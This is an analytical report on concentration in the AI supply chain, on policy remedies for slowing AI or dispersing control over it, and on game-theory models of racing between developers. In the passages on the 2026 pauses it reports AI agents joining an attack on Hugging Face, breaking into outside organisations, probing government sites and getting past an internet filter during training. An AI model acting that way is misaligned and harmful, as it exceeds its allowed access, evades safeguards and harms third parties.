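# Political obstacles to slowing AI development or dispersing control over it

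## Where AI is concentrated, what remedies are proposed and whose consent they need

A few companies hold most of the capacity to build advanced artificial intelligence, and nearly all of them are subject to the Chinese or American government. Economists call this concentration, meaning that a few companies or states hold most of a market, resource or capability. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, cites counts by the research organisation Epoch AI of 164 frontier models (models at or near the highest capability yet reached) from 2025, of which Chinese organisations released 79 and American organisations 68.

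Some people object to this arrangement because they think the most capable systems are improving faster than anyone can make them safe. They want a slowdown, meaning any measure that lowers the pace of improvement, up to a full pause. Others object to who is in charge and want dispersal, meaning any measure that spreads control over AI among more companies, public bodies or countries. Many people want some of both. The companies and governments that stand to lose money, market position or military advantage can often block either remedy, in law or in practice.

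### From chipmaking machines to models

A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest capability yet reached. It needs compute, the processing power used to train and run models, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. In *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Ganesh Sitaraman divides the supply chain into hardware, cloud infrastructure, models and the applications that most people see. Hardware has its own chain of separate trades.

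The chip supply chain is narrowest at lithography, the step that prints circuit patterns on silicon. The most advanced chips need scanners that use extreme-ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. The American company Nvidia dominates AI chip design, and Akimitsu puts the leading supplier's share of AI accelerators at about 86%. Nvidia outsources manufacturing, chiefly to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which took a record 72.5% of the world's contract chipmaking in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). The same estimates, reprinted in The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026), put Samsung second with 5.9% and China's SMIC third with 5.4%. These figures cover all contract-made chips, including simple ones for televisions and notebooks. Akimitsu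 puts Taiwan's share of the most advanced logic chips at 92%, though the source for that figure dates from 2021.

An AI accelerator also needs very fast memory stacked beside the processor. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply all of this memory, and the largest of them supplies about 57%. TSMC also does roughly 90% of advanced packaging, the step that joins the memory and processor into one working part.

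Cloud providers rent out compute from their own data centres, and three of them hold most of the market. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon Web Services took 26% of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to figures from the market-research firm Synergy reported in Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026). Their combined 61% was slightly below the 63% reported a year earlier in Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). Oracle and Alibaba had 4% each. SpaceX, which bought the AI developer xAI earlier in the year, entered the list with 3%, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, entered with 2%. AI services make up only about a third of this market, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026), so these shares are a better measure of concentration in cloud computing than in AI.

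Ownership of AI chips, by contrast, became more concentrated, at least up to the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle then owned 71% of the world's AI compute, up from 63% in early 2024. An Epoch AI newsletter puts the share at about two-thirds, which suggests that such estimates are rough. It adds that many developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, depend almost entirely on these five companies for their compute. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* reports that Google holds around a quarter of all the AI compute sold since 2022, about three quarters of it in chips Google designed. Google also rents out compute and trains frontier models, competing with some of its own customers.

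More companies compete at the model level. Sitaraman, writing in early 2025, listed OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic as the leaders, with France's Mistral as a foreign rival and China's DeepSeek as a recent surprise. On OpenRouter, a service that routes software developers' requests to models from many companies, the largest provider held 19% of usage in July 2026 and no other reached 16%. Chinese developers together accounted for about 66% of usage. These shares are a weak guide to the whole market because OpenRouter is only one platform, and its customers may differ from the people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly.

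### Measuring concentration on one scale

Percentages like these are hard to compare, because "the top three hold 61%" and "one firm holds 57%" describe different things. Competition authorities use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage shares of everyone in a market:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

If three firms have shares of 60%, 20% and 20%, the index is 3,600 + 400 + 400 = 4,400. Four equal firms give 4 × 625 = 2,500. A monopoly gives the maximum, 100² = 10,000. Squaring makes large shares count for much more than small ones. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same value, so a market at 4,400 is about as concentrated as one with 2.3 equal firms. US agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

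Akimitsu applies this index to the whole AI supply chain, from models back to the minerals in the chips, with data as of July 2026. The method adds the squared shares of the participants that a source names and omits the small ones that the source groups together, so each result is a lower bound. For cloud services, the shares of late 2025 give 29² + 20² + 13² = 1,410. The same calculation gives 1,293 with the shares for the third quarter of 2026.

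| Level | What counts as one participant | HHI | Equivalent number of equal participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | company | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud infrastructure | company | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip-design software | company | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | company | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | company | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | company | about 10,000 | 1.0 |
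| Cobalt refining | country | 6,241 | 1.6 |
| Rare-earth processing | country | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Gallium production | country | 9,804 | 1.0 |

Akimitsu's main finding is that concentration rises upstream, from the models that get most of the attention to the physical inputs. The levels at the top of the table fall below the 1,800 mark, and most of the others lie several times above it. A second result is that an upstream supplier's power lies in refusing to sell rather than in raising its price. If an input makes up a share θ of a product's cost, a 1% rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by only about θ%. Gallium is a negligible part of the cost of a chip, so a higher price hardly matters to a chipmaker, but having no gallium at all would matter a great deal. China used this power when it put gallium under export licensing in 2023 and banned its export to the United States in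 2024.

The table's rise in concentration is convincing as far as lithography, because every row to that point counts companies. The rows below count countries, so a country with twenty competing refineries scores the same as a country with one. Models also look less dispersed when counted by country. Akimitsu gives an index of 5,539 for the nationality of frontier developers in 2026, close to the figure for cobalt mining (5,562). The 2026 figure is based on only 23 models released by July, however, and the full-year counts for 2025 give a little over 4,000. Part of the rise towards the minerals therefore comes from a change in what the index counts.

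Akimitsu also concludes that the most concentrated levels are beyond the reach of antitrust law because they are in foreign or state hands. This is true of ASML and Chinese refineries, but not of AI accelerators, since American agencies can investigate Nvidia. The paper gives a leading share of 86% for accelerators but no index, which by its own method would be at least 86², or 7,396. Some of its other data are also weak. Several chip figures are analysts' estimates for 2025, and the paper uses cloud revenue to estimate the amount of computing equipment, which nobody reports directly. Akimitsu also concedes that a high share does not prove that a firm can raise its prices, for instance when its buyer is powerful too.

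In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) partly support this with a quite different method. They collected over 13,000 public documents, used a language model to extract the business ties described in them, and computed an HHI from the number of ties each company has. Compute and hardware were the most concentrated part of the network, ahead of models and data. The index counts reported relationships instead of sales, so its values cannot be compared with Akimitsu's, and the search started from 36 model developers, which tilts the coverage towards them. They also say that concentration is rising over time, but their evidence is mixed, because one of the three measures they cite is the equivalent number of equal actors, and an increase in that number points to less concentration.

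### Two families of remedy

A remedy can need the consent of those with the legal authority to adopt it and of those who must cooperate for it to work. A company has no formal vote on a law that binds it, but it can challenge the law in court, withhold technical information, move its investment or help defeat legislators who support the law.

The main instruments of slowdown are these:

- A frontier developer can pause its own training or hold back a model, which takes only the consent of its board and of investors prepared to see rivals gain.
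- Several developers can agree to slow together, which takes every developer near the frontier and probably an antitrust waiver, meaning the government's permission for competitors to make an agreement that competition law might otherwise forbid.
- A legislature can require a licence to train models above a set level of compute or capability, which in the United States ordinarily takes both houses of Congress and the president, or a state legislature and governor where federal law leaves them room.
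- A government can restrict exports of chips or chipmaking machines on its own authority, though the restriction leaks unless other supplying countries, such as the Netherlands in the case of ASML, join in.
- State and local authorities can refuse permits or grid connections to new data centres within their own borders, and a developer can then look for a site elsewhere.
- The United States and China can cap training by agreement, which takes both governments, some means of verification by which each can check the other, and two-thirds of the US Senate if the agreement is a formal treaty.

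Sitaraman proposes several of the instruments of dispersal, and Akimitsu adds the last one:

- Antitrust agencies can challenge mergers and partnerships between cloud providers and developers, and need a court to agree if the companies fight.
- Structural separation, a rule that bars one company from owning businesses at two levels of the same supply chain, takes an act of the legislature or a court order at the end of an antitrust case.
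- Rules on equal access and interoperability, which oblige a cloud provider to serve all customers on fair terms and make it easier for them to switch, take a legislature or a regulator with the necessary powers, and a good deal of technical cooperation from the provider.
- A public cloud takes a legislature willing to pay for it, and a chip supplier willing to sell to it.
- A developer can release an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, without asking anybody in most cases.
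- A country can build sovereign AI, capacity that it owns or controls so as to depend less on foreign suppliers, if its treasury pays and if the chip supplier and that supplier's government allow the sale.
- Governments can pay for second sources of concentrated inputs through guaranteed purchases or price floors, which takes their finance ministries and many years.

Akimitsu offers some encouragement for the last of these. China holds 32% of the world's graphite reserves but processes 93% of the graphite, and it refines 79% of the cobalt despite having hardly any cobalt ore. The concentration is in processing capacity, which others can also build. But no private firm will finance a refinery if the incumbent can cut its prices until the newcomer fails, so Akimitsu thinks governments must guarantee the demand.

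### Where slowdown and dispersal conflict

An agreement to slow AI development is easier with fewer parties. If each party has an independent 90% chance of keeping its word, the probability that all comply is 73% (0.9³) for three parties and 28% for twelve. In practice the chances are not independent, and one defection gives the others a reason to defect, a problem studied in detail using models of racing between developers. Each new developer that dispersal brings to the frontier is another party that must consent and be monitored. An open-weight release adds an unlimited number of parties, and its developer cannot take the model back.

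Slowing AI development can also work against dispersing control over it. A licence costs a start-up more, relative to its size, than it costs Google, and a cap on training preserves the ranking of companies at the time it takes effect. If the leading companies agreed to produce less and keep newcomers out, their agreement would be close to a cartel under competition law.

Dispersing control over AI conflicts with slowing it more at some levels of the supply chain than at others. Sastry and colleagues argued in 2024, in a paper that Akimitsu cites, that governments can govern AI through compute because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and its supply chain is highly concentrated. A second maker of extreme-ultraviolet scanners, in a country outside the agreement, would weaken governments' ability to do this. A public cloud running on the same Nvidia chips would leave that ability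 mostly intact, because a government that can count Amazon's chips can also count its own.

However, Akimitsu reports a claim by the economist Luigi Zingales that a firm which dominates its market has the means and the motive to buy political influence, which it then uses to protect its market. If that is right, smaller companies would be less able to defeat a law that slows them down. Dispersal would then make it easier for a legislature to impose a slowdown over the companies' objections, though it would make a voluntary deal between a few chief executives harder.

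### Who organises, and for whose benefit

The political difficulty of these remedies is an example of a collective-action problem, in which every member of a group would gain if all contributed to a common goal, but each does better by leaving the work to the others. Cleaner air is the usual example. People can breathe it whether or not they helped clean it, so many don't help.

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a small group whose members each have much at stake organises more easily than a large group whose members each have little. If an AI rule cost five companies $2 billion each and was worth $150 to each of 100 million people, the public would gain $15 billion and the companies would lose $10 billion, so the rule would be worth having. But a company could sensibly spend hundreds of millions to stop it, even if the other four spent nothing,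 while hardly anyone would give up a week's evenings to defend $150. Olson thought that large groups overcome this problem mostly when they can offer benefits only to members, such as a professional association's insurance or journal, or when they can compel people to join.

Both kinds of remedy would spread benefits widely and concentrate losses. A slowdown, if it lowers the risk of an accident or of misuse, would benefit nearly everyone, including people not yet born. Dispersal would partly benefit companies that do not exist yet and so cannot lobby. The losses would fall on a handful of chip suppliers, cloud providers and developers that know exactly what they would lose. Because they are few, these companies can more easily lobby against a common threat, but they could also more easily agree to slow down if they wanted to. Olson's argument helps predict which groups will organise easily,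 but not what they will organise for, and these companies' interests differ. For example, a public cloud would be a competitor for Amazon but a customer for Nvidia.

George Stigler, another economist, went further in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries as a rule acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, because the state can do things they cannot, such as keep out new competitors, hold back substitutes or enforce prices. In return, they provide votes and money. The usual view had been that governments regulate an industry to protect the public and that the industry resists. One of Stigler's tests used the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railways. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them and where the average rail haul was long, so that trucks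 threatened the railways less. He expected these patterns if the limits followed the strength of the interests on each side. Later writers use the term regulatory capture for the shaping of regulation to serve the regulated industry instead of the public.

Sam Peltzman's 1976 paper built on Stigler's by adding that politicians also need consumers' votes and therefore seldom give an industry all it wants. Even with that correction, the theory predicts that large AI developers should accept licences, audits and reporting duties more readily than structural separation or equal access. They can afford to comply with the first three, while smaller rivals cannot, but separation and equal access would take away an advantage they already have. A developer's support for a licence is therefore poor evidence of its motives, since a company that sincerely feared its own product might support the same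 rule.

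## Why a frontier developer does not slow down alone

A developer needs only a willing board and patient investors to slow down alone. OpenAI and Anthropic both did so in 2026 without waiting for anyone else, but they paused only parts of their work, and earlier that year Anthropic had withdrawn a promise to stop if its safeguards fell behind. Even a company that would like the whole industry to slow down may have good reason to keep going if it expects its rivals to keep going.

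### Two games with different solutions

Suppose developers A and B each choose to slow down or race, without knowing the other's choice. The payoffs below are illustrative, and higher is better. Each cell gives A's payoff, then B's.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If developer B slows down, developer A gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing down. A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they could get by slowing down together. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

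Better information alone would not stop the race. If A could watch every computer in B's data centres and saw that B had slowed down, A would still race, because racing would give it 4 and slowing down would give it 3. A government could change this by fining any developer that races. If the fine is worth more than 1, racing gives less than 3 against a slow rival and less than 1 against a fast one, so each developer does better by slowing down whatever the other does. The government would still need inspectors to find out whom to fine.

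Developers that face the same choice many times can punish each other. Suppose each slows until the other races, and from then on always races. A cheat gets 4 once and 2 in every later round, instead of 3 every time. If a developer values each round at a fraction δ of the one before, cheating does not pay as long as

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ),

which holds when δ is at least one half. This threat is much weaker if a single round can settle the race, since a developer that expects to win outright has no later rounds to fear.

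Now suppose both developers think an unsafe system would be bad even for the company that built it first. A developer that races while the other slows then gets only 3, and if both slow, each gets 4.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

A now does best by doing whatever B does. This is a stag hunt, named after a story of hunters who can catch a stag together but are each tempted to leave and catch a hare alone. If A thinks B will slow with probability p, slowing gives A an average of 4p + 1(1 − p) and racing gives 3p + 2(1 − p), so slowing is better when p is above one half. Trustworthy verification is enough, without fines, because it raises p. A needs more confidence in B if being left behind is worse. For example, if slowing alone gives 0 instead of 1, p must be above two thirds.

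It is hard to tell which game a developer is playing. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* recounts a June 2026 report in which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote that the company would pause only if its competitors at the frontier verifiably did the same. That is the right policy in a stag hunt. But a developer that intends to race also gains if its rival slows, whatever payoffs it faces, so it too has reason to say it would pause on the same terms.

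### How the number of competitors affects safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models caution as a sliding scale rather than a choice between slowing and racing. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its system first. That system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

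A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The larger μ is, the more skill matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is large, teams differ so much in ability that dropping precautions seldom changes the winner.

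Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by departing alone. The simplest case is one where no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose that all choose the same s and one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se and the team gains εse/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the loss balance at

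s = μ/(en),

or at complete safety if μ is at least en. With μ = 1 and e = 1, the probability of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five.

If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses safety of x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, so the weakest teams gamble most. If every team knows every capability, the best team wins and its safety is Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. The paper's formulas give these probabilities of disaster when μ = 1:

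| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity means less risk throughout the model. Ignorance is the safest condition, a result that surprised the authors. Shared knowledge is safer than private knowledge when enmity and μ are both low, as in the lower half of the table, but private knowledge is safer at full enmity once μ is above 1.

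More teams usually mean more danger, except when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a great deal. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3.0% to 1.3%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

Real developers learn a good deal about each other from benchmark scores and product releases, so their situation is probably closest to the case of shared knowledge. In that case an extra team always raises the risk, because with more teams the best two tend to be closer in capability. Dispersal that creates new frontier developers would therefore make racing worse, and so would an open-weight release that helps the runner-up catch the leader, even if it adds no new team. A public cloud for hospitals and universities, by contrast, adds no team to the race. Where no team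 knows any team's capability, including its own, the risk depends on the number of teams multiplied by the enmity between them, so twice as many teams with half the enmity are no more dangerous.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge. But their model leaves out the power the winner would have over everyone else, which is why many people want control of AI dispersed. It also has a single prize, whereas real developers sell one AI model after another to customers who can leave. The model is more useful for predicting the direction of these effects than their size.

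The paper's result about knowledge concerns knowledge of capability, so it does not directly count against verifying that a rival is taking precautions. In practice, though, an inspector who confirmed those precautions would probably also learn how close the rival is to winning. According to the paper, teams could agree to leave the equilibrium, but secrecy makes such agreements harder to reach.

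### What a developer would lose by pausing

Anthropic's revenue grew 12-fold in 2025 to nearly $4.6 billion, according to *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion in the same period of 2025.

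A frontier developer's revenue depends on new models. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's sales in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old. It also cites an Epoch AI estimate that open models trail closed ones by only about four months. If a developer released no models for half a year, its customers could therefore switch to open models that were roughly as good and pay only the cost of running them, assuming the makers of open models did not pause too.

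OpenAI's experience in late 2026 suggests how much revenue one weak release can cost a developer. Its sales rose quickly after it launched GPT-6 in September, but its next major model, GPT-6.2, disappointed users. Annualized revenue (roughly, recent sales scaled up to a year) ended November at $50 billion, about the same as two months earlier. That was nearly 20% below the company's internal forecast, according to *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times. The figures come from unnamed people familiar with the matter.

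Developers also have to reserve compute years in advance. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Of this, $69.8 billion is due within 12 months. Third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, or $67.8 billion a year at that rate, slightly less than those payments. Anthropic can cancel some of the contracts, but Yeni Şafak reports that it must pay at least $417 billion whatever happens to its business. OpenAI has committed around $750 billion to the end of the decade.

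These bills are a better argument against a long pause than against a short one. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and received roughly $105 billion more from its stock listing and a concurrent private share sale. That would cover the coming year's commitments about three times over. OpenAI had more than $130 billion but was losing money much faster. Its operating loss in the third quarter was about $13.5 billion, including pay in shares, against Anthropic's $567 million, according to a Financial Times report cited by the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 in *傳OpenAI募資受阻 IPO延至明年上半年*. Either company could afford to stop for a few months, but it could not easily pay for the compute it has ordered for later years unless its revenue keeps growing or investors keep providing money.

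By early December 2026, Anthropic had gone public and OpenAI had not. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. The company sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). The shares closed that day at just over $97, up 17% (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). They later fell below the offer price for a time, then recovered to 45% above it.

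OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June. On 12 September its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the listing, citing safety (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026, *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*). He called it an "ill-advised moment" to go public (Stan, 2026, *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*). OpenAI now plans to list in the first half of 2027. In September it sought to raise $30 billion privately at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, then cut the target to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion and still struggled to find enough buyers, 聯合新聞網 reports. One investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic described OpenAI as the biggest loser from Anthropic's listing. The two companies compete for capital as well as customers, and if a developer pauses, its investors may prefer a rival that did not.

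Staff also have a financial stake in the share price. Anthropic's employees, apart from its founders, could sell up to 10% of their shares from the first day of trading, but most existing holders must wait up to 180 days to sell the rest, and the founders up to a year. A pause that lowered the share price during that time would reduce the value of shares they cannot yet sell. Developers also use shares to attract researchers, so a lower price makes it easier for rivals to hire those researchers away. Financial interest does not decide every employee's position, however. The researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic on 8 September and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives, according to the Swedish report *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*, published by Dagens PS. AI shares fell sharply after the chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX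 all backed a slower pace that month, according to the same report, which suggests that investors expected a slowdown to cost money.

### What Anthropic told investors about slowing

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October. A prospectus must disclose risks to the business, and this one includes the possibility that AI poses "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Anthropic warned that its safety precautions "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors that do not adopt similar constraints" (quoted in Yeni Şafak). It also acknowledged that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate them and put safeguards in place (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

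Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, describe an earlier draft of the filing. In it, Anthropic told prospective investors that new models drive customers' use and therefore revenue, and that no company can stay at the frontier without releasing models in a steady, overlapping sequence. Anthropic also said the returns on its safety spending were unclear. The draft did not give the amount, but Anthropic had said separately that about 6% of its research compute went to safety in a sample week in July.

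In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi concludes from the public version of the filing that Anthropic will voluntarily let outside evaluators work inside the company, but will slow development only if the whole industry does. On his reading, Anthropic also expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't get its models to do the work of improving their successors. If so, the company is telling shareholders that its business depends on the capability that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, most wants the industry to approach slowly.

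Lawyers write risk factors partly to protect a company from later lawsuits, so a warning about losing ground is not a forecast. Ordinary shareholders also cannot order Anthropic to race its competitors. The company is a public benefit corporation, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a legal duty to balance shareholders' financial interests against responsible AI development and the interests of people its conduct affects. A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company elects most of the directors, and the seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. Investors would have to apply pressure through the share price and the terms on which they supply more capital.

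On the day of Anthropic's IPO, Amodei promised to pace training and deployment for as long as it takes to be confident the systems are safe. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that he added that Anthropic "will not bend to either business or political pressure". The commitment is broad, but Anthropic decides when it is confident enough.

### The pledge and the pauses of 2026

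Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules that ties safeguards to the capabilities of its models, once committed the company to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The best team in Armstrong's model behaves similarly when everyone knows everyone's capability, becoming more cautious as its lead grows.

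The pauses later that year followed a series of break-ins. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of about 1,200 agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. Roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to an August 2026 investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. The two-week pause covered the training that prepares its latest models for deployment. The company also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

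Anthropic had similar trouble. On 30 July it disclosed that three of its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published at the end of August, reported that the company had halted cyber evaluations by outsiders and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The rest of its training continued.

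OpenAI's pause in September was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had decided to "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026). The wording leaves it unclear whether training without tools also stopped. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI made a restart conditional on better safeguards. I don't know how long the pause lasted, but the company was selling GPT-6.2 by the end of November.

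News broke on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after the model did badly in safety evaluations. This is the best evidence against the claim that developers never slow down alone. OpenAI had strong reasons to release a competing model, because Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 six days earlier and OpenAI was trying to raise $30 billion. Still, OpenAI released a successor within about two months.

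The cost of these decisions is hard to isolate. OpenAI's revenue was flat in October and November, but the Wall Street Journal attributed this largely to the poor reception of GPT-6.2, not to the model OpenAI held back. Even if holding back that model caused the whole shortfall against OpenAI's forecast, the decision would have cost about $12 billion in annualized revenue. The August pauses probably cost much less, since neither company withdrew an existing product.

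These pauses also followed failures in the companies' own systems. A developer whose agents break into other people's computers faces lawsuits, angry customers and possibly new laws, so stopping for a few weeks can be in its own interest even if no rival stops. A harder test of whether a developer will slow down alone is asking it to give up revenue to reduce a danger that would fall mostly on others. Anthropic's release of Opus 5.5, ten days after Amodei had called for a slower pace, is closer to that test. According to Dagens PS, the company explained that it wanted to slow models capable of fully automating AI research, not those it was already selling. That distinction is coherent, but it exempted every product Anthropic was then making money from.

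### The "race to the top"

Anthropic defends staying in the race by arguing that a careful developer can make its rivals more careful. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top". Anthropic publishes safety techniques that others can adopt, and its responsible practices attract staff, so other companies copy the practices to compete for the same people. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. If he is right, caution brings a developer some of the gains that would otherwise come only from racing, and the payoffs move closer to those of a stag hunt.

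Some evidence suggests that safety practices spread between developers. Anthropic committed in September to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and Amodei notes that a White House accord with leading AI companies later advocated similar steps. The summer's break-ins may explain the accord's position as well as Anthropic's example does. Hosting evaluators is also a much smaller sacrifice than missing a release. Pausing would be a large sacrifice, and Anthropic gave up its promise to do so before its rivals had matched it. The race to the top may therefore work best for precautions that do little to weaken a developer's competitive position.

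The main objection is that Anthropic also speeds up other developers. Amodei concedes that the strategy works better for the leading company, but that being ahead speeds up the field. OpenAI spent much of 2026 trying to catch up with Anthropic in coding tools, according to the Wall Street Journal. In Armstrong's model, a careful leader can take every safety precaution and still win if its lead is large enough, which would be a reason for the most careful company to get far ahead. But none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has stayed in front for long, as Yeni Şafak notes, so in practice Anthropic has been one more strong team close to the others.

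Amodei could reply that if Anthropic had never existed, its researchers and investors would have gone to less careful companies, and the race would have been just as fast. Nobody can observe what would have happened. The reply is more convincing as a defense of staying in the industry today, when several other companies can build comparable models, than of founding Anthropic in 2021, when fewer could.

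Amodei still rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. He says, however, that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. He proposes legislation to limit how much of the work of improving AI is handed to AI systems. Such a law would also bind OpenAI and Google, so Anthropic would lose much less of its competitive position by obeying it than by stopping alone.

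## Why rival developers cannot easily agree to slow down together

A developer that won't slow down alone might still agree to slow down together with its rivals. But competitors that agree to reduce or delay output risk breaking antitrust (competition) law. In September 2026, leaders of four large AI developers publicly backed a slower pace, and customers sued the developers within a week.

### What Amodei proposed and who agreed

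The proposal behind the lawsuit came from Anthropic's chief executive, whose *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, and he thought this had sped up progress drastically since the summer. Second, the attack on Hugging Face had shown him that a swarm of agents could go after targets nobody had given it. He worried that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

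Amodei had seen little sense in a pause in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He now thinks that an extra year or two, spent on learning to make models behave as intended, would greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure. By "pacing" he does not mean a halt. Training would continue, but companies would take the time to make each model safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. His plan has three steps:

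1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the others comply.

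The agreement between developers causes most of the legal trouble. Holland & Knight, an American law firm, gives the example of an agreement under which a model that could break into software unaided at a certain success rate would have to pass set safety tests before its developer released it or trained it further. Developers might also agree to limit the compute they use in training, the kinds of training run they do, or their use of AI to improve AI.

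Anthropic adopted the first step by itself. OpenAI's Sam Altman replied the same day that he agreed about pacing and that OpenAI would also give evaluators such access, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026). Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, which develops the Grok models, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed agreement that day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Altman made a definite promise only about the evaluators, whom a company can admit without asking its competitors.

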